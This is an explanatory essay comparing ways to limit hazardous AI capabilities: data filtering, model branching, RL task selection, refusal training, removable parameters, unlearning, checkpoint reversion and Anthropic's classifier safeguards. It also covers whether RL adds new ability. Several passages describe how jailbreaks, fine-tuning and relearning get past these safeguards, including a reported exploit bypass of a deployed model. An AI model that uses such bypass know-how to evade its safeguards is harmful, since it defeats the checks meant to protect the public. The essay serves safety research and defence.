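Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, has proposed releasing models using late restoration. He assumes that dual-use biology is useful to a fairly small number of scientists, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. The developer would pretrain and mid-train one model on filtered data, then split it into two branches. The general branch would get ordinary post-training and serve more than 99% of users. The dual-use branch would continue pretraining on the removed data and other sensitive material before getting ordinary post-training. Only users who registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

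For a biology model, the developer might filter the corpus before pretraining and store the flagged papers instead of deleting them. It would then pretrain the model, mid-train it on data passed through the same filter, and save a checkpoint. Next, it would test the checkpoint on a benchmark such as WMDP-Bio, where a filtered model should score near chance when the options are hidden. A higher score means that relevant text has slipped through, and finding this out before training splits into separate branches saves a lot of work.

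The developer fine-tunes the general model from the checkpoint and runs RL on tasks that include no specialised virology. To make the restricted model, it returns to the same checkpoint and continues next-token training on the stored papers, mixed with general text. It checks that the test score has recovered and that other abilities haven't declined. Then it repeats post-training, this time with tasks useful to working biologists and refusals that allow for their work.

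By Olmo 3's proportions, the second round of fine-tuning and RL would cost about 11% as much as pretraining. Restoring the removed text would add about 8%, or 17% if half the mix were general text. The restricted model would therefore cost about 20% to 30% as much as a pretraining run. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two very different models, but pretraining a second model from scratch would clearly cost several times more.

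Most users would probably lose little with the general model, which O'Brien suggests might serve people up to about the first year of a PhD. A vaccine researcher would apply for the restricted model. It would be harder to decide whether to trust applicants such as a virology student or the founder of a small biotechnology company, who have a plausible need but no institution to vouch for them, and no training method can settle that question. The restricted weights would also be a target for theft because they would contain the removed knowledge in usable form. The developer could publish the general model's weights but would have to keep the restricted ones on its own servers.

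Roland and colleagues point out that running a second full model for a small group of users is inefficient. With adapters, one base model can serve everyone, and the provider attaches the virology adapter only for users with permission. But performance generally fell when the researchers attached more than one adapter at once, which would be a problem for a user who needs both virology and cybersecurity.

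O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which the provider keeps one filtered model and gives trusted users access to a database of dual-use papers. The provider could withdraw this access at any time. Filtered models can still use text in the prompt, but the test that showed this supplied each question with the one abstract that answered it. Real research is harder, and a model with no background in a subject may struggle to find the right papers or notice when they conflict.

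### Choosing the tasks for reinforcement learning

Branching changes what a model knows, and developers can also limit its skills by choosing what it practises in RL. Each RL environment is a separate item with its own tasks, tools and scoring, so reviewers can go through a list and remove those that train a hazardous ability, such as breaking into computer systems. Nobody could review trillions of tokens of text that way. Reviewers can also keep an environment but change what it rewards, for instance by giving points for repairing a software flaw and none for exploiting it.

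Some training recipes make it simpler to exclude a hazardous capability. A developer that trains separate expert models before combining them, as DeepSeek did, could leave out one expert, or reserve it for a restricted set of customers, without retraining the others. Exclusion is harder when a developer buys environments from outside suppliers, because the developer has to know what is in them. The safeguard then depends partly on what its contracts require.

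A developer can wait until RL begins to decide which environments to exclude, and if it tests checkpoints during training, it can still drop an environment partway through. Excluding environments hurts people who need related skills for good purposes, such as security staff who want a model to find flaws before attackers do. It is uncertain how much hazardous skill these exclusions prevent, since Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking ability despite them.

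Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable tasks and enough chips can give the model the practice that the developer left out. This takes more work than fine-tuning on a collection of papers, because the attacker has to build tasks that a program can score and pay for the computing time for the model's many attempts.

### Rewarding refusal and safe completion

RL can also directly train a model's willingness to help. A grader, usually another language model, scores each response, giving high marks for declining a harmful request and low marks for declining a harmless one. In safe completion, the grader judges the answer rather than the request, and rewards the most useful answer that leaves out details that could help someone cause severe harm. A model trained this way might respond to a question about a dangerous virus by explaining how the disease spreads and how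 vaccines work, but give no laboratory procedures. This suits dual-use questions, because the user's purpose is often unclear from the wording.

Developers can adjust these rewards until shortly before release, and a provider can retrain and replace a hosted model afterwards. The main drawback is that the model refuses requests it should answer, and earlier choices about data filtering can make this worse. When Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, the model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, while the model with token removal did not. If this result holds in larger models, developers that filter whole documents should expect refusals to need more work.

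The standard objection is that refusal training hides an ability without removing it, and Roland and colleagues say the same of output filters and classifiers. The objection is correct that the ability remains in the model's parameters. For an open-weight model, the objection is close to decisive, because anyone can fine-tune the refusals away.

The objection is weaker for a hosted model. Ordinary users can't alter the parameters, so they have to find wording that gets past the training, and the provider can retrain the model once it notices. Refusal can also depend on who is asking and why, whereas removing knowledge from the model denies it to everyone, including vaccine researchers.

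What a user gains by bypassing a model's refusals depends on what the model learned earlier. Rathi and Radford think filtering and refusal training can reinforce each other. A user who bypasses the refusals of a filtered model gains less. The combination would protect least against hazardous skill, which a model can learn from ordinary tasks that no filter would remove.

A provider loses much of this protection if it lets customers fine-tune the hosted model, since they may train the refusals away, deliberately or by accident. A developer that relies on refusals also has to measure what the model can do without them, as xAI did with Grok 4, and then decide whether the risk of keeping those capabilities is acceptable.

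### Removable parameters and unlearning

Knowledge spread through billions of parameters is hard to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to confine targeted knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that a developer could delete that part later. A gradient shows how training would change each parameter in response to a piece of text. Their method, selective gradient masking, sets chosen parts of the gradient to zero so that the corresponding parameters don't change.

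They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the stand-in for a hazardous subject. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units (two kinds of component that process the text). Training then depended on the label:

- Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters.
- For a tenth of the other text, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
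- The remaining text could change every parameter.
- After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

After the deletion, the model trained with selective gradient masking predicted biology text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute. Filtering out the biology articles instead produced a model that did about as well as an ordinary one trained with 5%. On general knowledge, selective gradient masking lost the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it lost 38%. A filter that removed only biology articles lost 7% in those subjects, and a stricter filter that also removed those subjects lost 67%.

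The deletion was about as durable as filtering. Bringing the model back to the level of an unfiltered one took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology, compared with 85 to 92 million for the filtered models and 13 million for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU.

The main advantage over filtering is in handling text that the labels miss. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues treated Spanish as the unwanted subject and left some of it unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. Once the reserved part begins to specialise, further text on the subject mostly changes that part, whether or not the text is labelled. With filtering, the model learns normally from anything the filter lets through.

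A developer could also keep two versions, giving vetted users the model with the reserved part and everyone else the model without it. With the default settings, the full version performed poorly in biology, matching an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Looser masking raised this figure to 70%, but deleting the reserved part then removed less of the capability, leaving the public version at 12% instead of 1%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the remaining capability would be in a large model, which an experiment on a 254-million-parameter model can't show.

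Roland and colleagues use a similar method, GRAM, which adds a separate module for each subject and lets the provider switch modules on or off for each user. It matched filtering in their 800-million-parameter models, and users could have several modules at once without the losses that adapters caused. GRAM was also better than filtering at withholding subjects when half the training text was unlabeled. An ordinary model needed only 60% of its training compute to match GRAM on the withheld subjects, compared with 85% to match the filtered models.

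These methods only partly fit the case for late control. The developer has to set aside the parameters before pretraining, and the only decisions left for later are whether to delete them and for which users. Roland and colleagues also don't know how post-training would affect the separation. If RL on science problems spreads knowledge from a module into the shared parameters, deleting the module before release will remove less knowledge than the developer expects. Researchers could test this in one extra experiment by running RL on a model with modules, deleting one, and measuring what knowledge remains.

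Unlearning needs no preparation, so a developer can apply it to a finished model. Its weakness is durability, and in Roland and colleagues' comparison too, a short fine-tuning run mostly reversed it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a way to make the model itself harder to retrain. The method works on gates, components that control how strongly a signal passes through a layer. For a gate with weights w, layer input h and combined input u = wᵀh, the change that training makes to w is proportional to

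c φ′(u) h

where φ′(u) is the slope of the gate's response and c collects the other factors. With the widely used SiLU gate, the slope approaches zero as u becomes very negative. The developer first trains a throwaway copy on related material to find the gates that matter for the unwanted capability, then adjusts the real model to push those gates into the flat region. Fine-tuning should then have little effect on them at first. An attacker's training can still change other parameters, including ones that feed into the gates, so the method seems more likely to slow relearning than to stop it.

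### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers save checkpoints throughout training, mainly in case something breaks. They can also run hazard tests on each checkpoint. If a score crosses a capability threshold (a level that requires stronger safeguards), they can return to the last checkpoint below the threshold and either release that version or change the data or tasks and resume training from there.

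Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes whatever knowledge, skill or willingness the later training added, and the developer doesn't have to know which task caused the problem. It also discards everything useful the model learned in the same period. For Olmo 3, returning to the checkpoint before RL would have lost RL's gains in reasoning and instruction following, and returning to the base model would have lost most of the later improvement in mathematics. A commercial developer under pressure to release would probably resume training with different tasks instead of accepting that loss.

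Reverting to an earlier checkpoint works only if tests detect the hazardous capability. If the tests underestimate what a checkpoint can do, the developer may revert to one that already has the capability, or not revert at all. The developer also has to test often enough to know when the capability began to rise. If the developer hosts the model, it can revert even after release by replacing the current version with an older one. After an open-weight release, it can publish the older version too, but users can keep using the newer one.

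### The safeguards compared

The entries under "last moment" apply to a single pass through training. A developer willing to repeat a stage can return to the checkpoint before it and apply the safeguard then.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Last moment to use it | Cost to useful ability | Use once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the mid-training mix | Mainly knowledge | Start of mid-training | Small if harmless science fills the gap | Some, if pretraining didn't already teach the subject |
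| Branch into general and dual-use models | Knowledge | After mid-training, with a filtered base | Small for most users; specialists need the restricted model | Protects the general model only |
| Leave hazardous tasks out of RL | Mainly skill | Start of RL, or partway through | Weaker at related work, such as defensive security | Some, until others supply the practice |
| Reward refusal and safe completion | Willingness | Just before release; later if hosted | Harmless requests refused | Very little |
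| Confine knowledge to removable parameters | Knowledge | Set up before pretraining; delete before release | About 5% of compute, more in neighbouring subjects | About as much as filtering, once deleted |
| Unlearn after training | Access to knowledge | Just before release; later if hosted | Possible damage to neighbouring subjects | Little, because fine-tuning soon reverses it |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Whatever later training added | Just before release; later if hosted | Everything useful learned since | Only if the developer never published the later version |

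A company that builds on someone else's base model, as Cursor does, can't use every method of control. Unless the original developer filtered the corpus or confined hazardous knowledge to removable parameters, the company has no base model without that knowledge to start from and no set of parameters it can delete to remove it. It can still choose RL tasks, train refusals, try unlearning and return to an earlier checkpoint. These methods give it real influence over the model's skill at hazardous tasks and its willingness to help with them, but the model will already have most of its hazardous knowledge when the company starts training it.

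## The case for putting safeguards around the finished model

A company that can't remove hazardous knowledge from a model can still control how people use the model, as long as it runs on the company's own servers. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, argued in 2026 that controlling use is the better way to protect against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had looked into filtering pretraining data and decided it was the wrong approach.

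Wei grants the main attraction of filtering, which is that if a model knew nothing useful about weapons, its developer wouldn't have to worry about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or thieves copying its parameters. But Anthropic found that removing only the text directly about chemical and biological weapons had fairly small effects on what its models could do in those areas. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei accepts that more research could have improved these results, but thinks an effective filter would probably have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry. He isn't convinced that the reduction in risk would outweigh the loss to science.

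He also expects filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they learned in training. He reports that Anthropic tried to filter for this too, but the filtering did not give enough assurance against misuse.

Wei's account seems to conflict with the positive results that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, but the effect they measured was also small.

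Wei's argument is based on the idea that hazardous ability comes with general ability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives an example from gene therapy, in which models predicted whether modified versions of a harmless virus would still assemble their outer shell. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task, yet the strongest ones, using reasoning alone, beat software built specifically for proteins. Their training data presumably included a great deal of biology, however, so the result doesn't show what a model trained on filtered data could do. Moonshot's model is more direct evidence, though from another field, because it kept most of its hacking skill after the company removed cybersecurity data.

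Wei limits his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He wouldn't rule out filtering material on subjects with little or no legitimate use, or papers on how developers keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

### How classifier safeguards work

Anthropic's classifiers start from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules might allow chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemicals under the strictest international controls. A language model then writes many example conversations, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden, and developers train the classifier on them. As *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains, developers can respond to a new threat by updating the rules and generating new examples, without retraining the main model. This is much of what Wei means when he calls the approach adaptable.

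The first version of Constitutional Classifiers checked prompts and responses separately. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that uses less computing power. (Wei is one of the two lead authors, so he is recommending a system he helped build.) The classifier reads each response together with the prompt, because a response that looks harmless alone may not be harmless in context. A lightweight check screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block it. The first check can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to review by the stronger classifier.

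In an early version, the first check cost about a third as much per conversation as the stronger classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 of the cost of running the stronger classifier on everything. More than three quarters of that went on the first check, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses numbers the main model has already computed while writing:

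p = σ(wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the main model's internal activity at token t, w and b are weights learned from labelled conversations, and σ converts the result to a probability of harm. During training, the researchers average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't make a whole conversation look harmful. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier, because each catches things the other misses. The full system adds about 1% to computing costs, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

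To test each version, Anthropic had people try to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when one strategy worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Safeguard | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (single classifier = 100) |
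|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | About 67 |
| Single classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 100 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | About 19 |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | Under 2.5 |

The three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. The counts are too small to rank the three systems, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. But outside the bounty programme, experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks (single strategies that work on most questions in a field) for the two-stage version without probes.

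Jailbreaks that get past a classifier can also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two known jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The wide gap between the two jailbreaks worries them because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce performance even less.

### One model in two configurations

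In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that they have the same parameters and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its outputs. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app notifies the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

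The difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 shows how much ability Fable 5's classifiers hold back. In a test on known Firefox browser flaws, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5's public users get roughly Opus 4.8's abilities for this kind of work.

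That holds only if users can't get past the classifiers. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cybersecurity tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 under its ordinary safeguards. About 100,000 attempts in a public competition produced no universal jailbreak, though the competitors attacked a similar system on Opus 4.8 and couldn't automate their attempts through the API. But testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer task, but not reliably through a whole one.

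Anthropic claims only that the classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It wants jailbreaks to take enough time and resources that it can detect and fix them before anyone uses them at scale. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic soon had to update the system quickly. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. By the time the government lifted the controls, less than three weeks later, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also found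 that several weaker models could do the same things, so the bypass had probably given attackers little extra capability.

This supports Wei's claim that developers can update classifiers quickly but must pretrain again to change a corpus filter. However, the new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, and Anthropic was responding to a technique that someone had already reported to it.

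A classifier can also block a lot of legitimate science. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, so public users lost much of what a broad filter would have removed. Unlike with a filter, Anthropic could reverse the decision. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had rewritten the rules with expert advice, retrained the classifier and cut these fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the older model, which left it unsuitable for professional biology research.

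### Access for verified users

Anthropic offers professionals wider access by turning off the safeguards for their field. It first released Mythos 5 to organisations that defend important software, without the cybersecurity safeguards. It planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biologists but keep the cybersecurity ones. This does not require training a second model, whereas O'Brien's proposal for a separate dual-use model would.

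Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same approach in the next version. Security and life-science professionals can apply for access through separate verification programmes, though at launch Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic also loosened the limits for the public, who can use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws but are still blocked from developing exploits.

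Verification leaves the parameters unchanged, so they contain the full hazardous capability whoever is using the model. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biology capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the parameters, but does not believe such states are currently prioritising this. A thief would run the model without the classifiers. A filtered model would be less useful to steal, although by Wei's own argument about tools, a thief could connect it to a search engine to make up for some of the missing knowledge.

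### O'Brien's replies

O'Brien welcomed Wei's account but thought people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. Anthropic has not published the experiments Wei described. O'Brien asked how the loss of dangerous capability compared with the loss of related, legitimate knowledge, and whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a multi-stage filter. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or agentic tasks written by experts, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

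O'Brien also asked what, if anything, Anthropic put in place of the documents it removed. In his own work, adding more general biology material made up for most of the damage that filtering did to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic didn't do this, its results could make filtering look more harmful to science than it has to be. O'Brien concedes, though, that the multiple-choice tests behind his own results have many limitations.

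Outsiders have little to check such claims against. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, the head of EleutherAI, said AI companies reveal little about pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien finds it hard to reconcile the positive published results with negative ones from OpenAI, and calls for more public research.

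His other main reply is that open-weight models have no outer protection, since anyone who downloads one can run it without a classifier. Wei's argument is about a company that hosts its models, so it doesn't address this. But O'Brien doesn't think filtering is enough for open-weight models either, and wants their developers to invest in techniques for making them resistant to tampering.

### What would count as evidence

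Wei didn't say what result would change his mind, but his reasons suggest he might be persuaded by a filter that stops a large model from helping with weapons, even when the model can search for information, and leaves it useful to working biologists. O'Brien thinks a good study of how filtering works at different model sizes would answer many of his questions. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to run one but lacked the computing power, and O'Brien would be delighted if Anthropic published its own. Rathi and Radford have begun to study this, but only with small models.

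A useful experiment would train two large models that differ only in whether their data was carefully filtered, with harmless biology replacing what was removed. Researchers would give both models search tools, then test them on expert-written agentic tasks and on ordinary biology research. If the filtered model did nearly as well on the hazardous tasks, or much worse on the ordinary research, Wei's case would be considerably stronger. If it did much worse on the hazardous tasks and about as well on the research, developers would have good reason to filter data even for models they host. So far, Anthropic has published much more evidence that its classifiers work than evidence that filtering doesn't work.

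### When the safeguard has to be ready

A developer can write the rules and generate the example conversations for a classifier safeguard, which is most of the work, while the main model is still training. The stronger classifier doesn't depend on the new model either. Cunningham and colleagues built one from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller existing model. The probe has to come later because it reads the main model's internal activity. Training a probe should be quick, but testers then need time with the complete system. The UK AI Security Institute was still testing Fable 5's safeguards when Anthropic released the model.

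Safeguards against misuse have to be ready by the day the developer opens wide access. When Anthropic previewed an earlier Mythos model to a limited group, it said that broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology classifier was still very broad, and Anthropic estimates that waiting for a much better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A developer that is short of time can therefore block too much at first and narrow the classifier later. Security against theft is needed before the public release, because the parameters are worth stealing as soon as the model has the hazardous capability.

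## Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring out what is already there?

A developer that has to secure a model from the moment it becomes dangerous needs to know when that happens, which depends on what RL does. If RL only makes a model better at choosing among things it could already do, the base model already has nearly all of the finished model's dangerous abilities. Publishing its parameters would be almost as risky as publishing the finished model's, and thorough tests before RL would reveal most of those abilities. If RL instead teaches new abilities, a base model could look harmless in every test and become dangerous in the last week of training.

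Researchers have debated this question since early 2025, mostly with evidence from mathematics, code and artificial puzzles. Those tasks are harmless, so any conclusion about hazardous abilities is an inference.

### Rare success and no success

Much of the argument is about a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

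pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so its pass@100 is about 63%. If RL raises the success rate per attempt to 63%, someone willing to run the old model 100 times already had about the same chance of getting a correct answer, even though the model seems to have gained a skill.

RL can also make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems on 1% of attempts, while an RL-trained version always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model would solve about one problem and the RL-trained model would solve 50. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 63 and the RL-trained model would still solve 50.

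A rare success helps an attacker only if they can recognise it. They can often check software by running it, but may need an experiment to check a laboratory procedure. A model that is right 1% of the time is therefore probably more useful for finding software flaws than for biology. RL that made the model reliable would remove much of the need to check, so it could add a lot of risk even if it added no new ability in the pass@k sense.

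### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, provided the best-known evidence that RL adds little. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RL on mathematics. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. They saw the same pattern in code and in problems that include images.

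They also followed a single RL run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 gradually fell.

Lucky guesses at short numerical answers probably don't explain why a base model does well when given hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models could solve. The base model solved 25 of these and produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. The RL-trained model had valid reasoning for 23 of its 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain success in the coding tests, where a program has to pass a full set of checks.

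To see whether the RL-trained model reasoned in new ways, they measured how well the base model predicted its responses. The measure was perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t of a response, T is the number of tokens, and P is the probability that the base model gives to each token. Low perplexity means the base model gives the response's tokens high probability on average. The RL-trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's most typical ones. This part of the evidence is thin because it covers two problems with 16 responses each. Perplexity is also an average per token, so a long solution can consist of plausible steps even though the base model would almost never write it from start to finish.

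By contrast, a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning from R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base model by a wide margin, however many attempts each was given. So even if RL added no ability, late training still could, because developers can include a stronger model's worked solutions in mid-training or supervised fine-tuning.

A recent replication is too small to add much evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a three-dollar experiment in which RL raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It calls the result decisive, but on a test of 30 problems, the drop in pass@64 would be one problem.

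Yue and colleagues used public training recipes from early 2025 and left open whether much more RL, or RL on tasks with many rounds of interaction, would give a different result. Large developers have since moved towards both. The study is good evidence that some RL mainly makes rare successes common, but it can't show that all RL does.

### New combinations of known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of tests partly explains this result. If a base model can already solve nearly every problem in a benchmark given enough attempts, training has little new to reward.

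The researchers built a task that no pretraining corpus would contain. It uses 25 functions that each change a string of letters and have uninformative names such as func_16. One function removes repeated letters and another removes vowels, so applying them in turn changes "balloon" to "balon" and then to "bln". The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately. Then they hid the definitions and ran RL on problems that combined two functions, rewarding only a correct final string. They tested the model on combinations of functions it had not practised during RL.

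After RL on problems with at most two functions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. RL on single functions produced almost none of this improvement. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the same two-function problems also produced almost none, and accuracy on three-function problems never exceeded 2.6%.

On problems with five functions, the RL-trained model's pass@k lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. If RL had only made rare successes common, the lead should have shrunk as attempts increased. It did shrink on problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could often solve given many tries.

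RL started from two-function problems that the model sometimes solved, and the resulting skill extended to longer combinations that it had almost never solved before RL. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a small model that learned to rewrite strings of symbols. After RL, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

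Other experiments suggest that a model needs some experience of combining skills before RL can help. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that knew the separate skills but had seen no combinations didn't improve. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a warm-up on combined problems raised accuracy on four-function string tasks to about 40% or 48%, depending on the functions, and RL then raised it to about 50% or 61%. Without the warm-up, accuracy stayed below 3% even when RL used twice as many training tokens.

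The effect of RL also depends on whether its training tasks combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by RL on separate mathematical skills mostly failed when a problem needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills did not reliably prepare models for combined tasks. It recommends training agents on whole sequences of actions rather than on isolated tool calls. Many RL environments for software and office work already do this, so they provide the kind of practice that seems most likely to produce new combinations of skills.

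Larger models show some of the same transfer. According to *Composition-RL* (2026), RL on two-part mathematics problems raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems to 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after ordinary RL. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. But these models could already solve many of the three-part problems, and the scores are averages over single attempts, so the results don't show that the models lacked the ability before.

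Yuan and colleagues also tested transfer to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic solved about 17% of three-number puzzles, and 35% after RL on string functions alone. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely. The result comes from two toy tasks, but it suggests that excluding hazardous tasks from RL may not be enough to control hazardous skill, because practice at combining steps in one subject might help a model combine the parts of a hazardous skill that it already has.

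RL may not find every kind of new strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a four-billion-parameter model learned to write simulations of bouncing objects and could combine what it had learned, but its success rate stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. A result from one small model is weak evidence about what much larger RL runs can discover.

### What earlier training has to supply

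Nobody outside the large developers knows exactly what data their base models were trained on, so it's hard to tell whether RL added a skill or brought out one the model already had. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by controlling all the training data. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. Then they ran RL on problems of different difficulty levels and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

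On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches the finding of Yue and colleagues. On harder problems, RL with tasks of 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The starting model could solve these tasks sometimes but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues call this the "edge of competence" and conclude that RL adds ability only there. This is consistent with RL learning only from tasks that the model sometimes solves.

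*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that the effect of RL depended on what the model had already learned, even with identical RL data. When a model had learned the separate skills, RL improved its performance by a margin that grew with more attempts. But a model that had already learned the combined task through fine-tuning matched its RL-trained version by 32 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues then varied how much of a second setting the model saw in pretraining, using only that setting's simplest problems. When these made up 1% of the data, RL could produce competence in the setting, even on problems of 20 operations, but it couldn't when they made up 0.1% or were absent. This suggests that a small amount of basic material left in a filtered corpus might be enough for RL to build on.

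How small is unclear. In this experiment, 1% was about 100 million tokens, a third of the amount used in O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack. If the share of the corpus matters rather than the amount, 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be 55 billion tokens, and even a mediocre filter should keep data on a specialised hazard far below that.

A third experiment divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and RL, both using problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. Models did best on these problems when most of the budget went to RL. On problems like those in the training data, single-attempt accuracy was highest when most of the budget went to mid-training and a little to RL. Mid-training seems to enable models to sometimes solve tasks they otherwise couldn't, so that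 RL has some successes to reward.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found evidence for this in a more natural setting. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on general text with a large share of mathematics and ran RL on checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL could raise pass@1 on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, though some runs at this stage failed. On harder problems, RL helped much more when 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning were added to pretraining. Making the model four times bigger raised its score before RL but did not increase the gain from RL.

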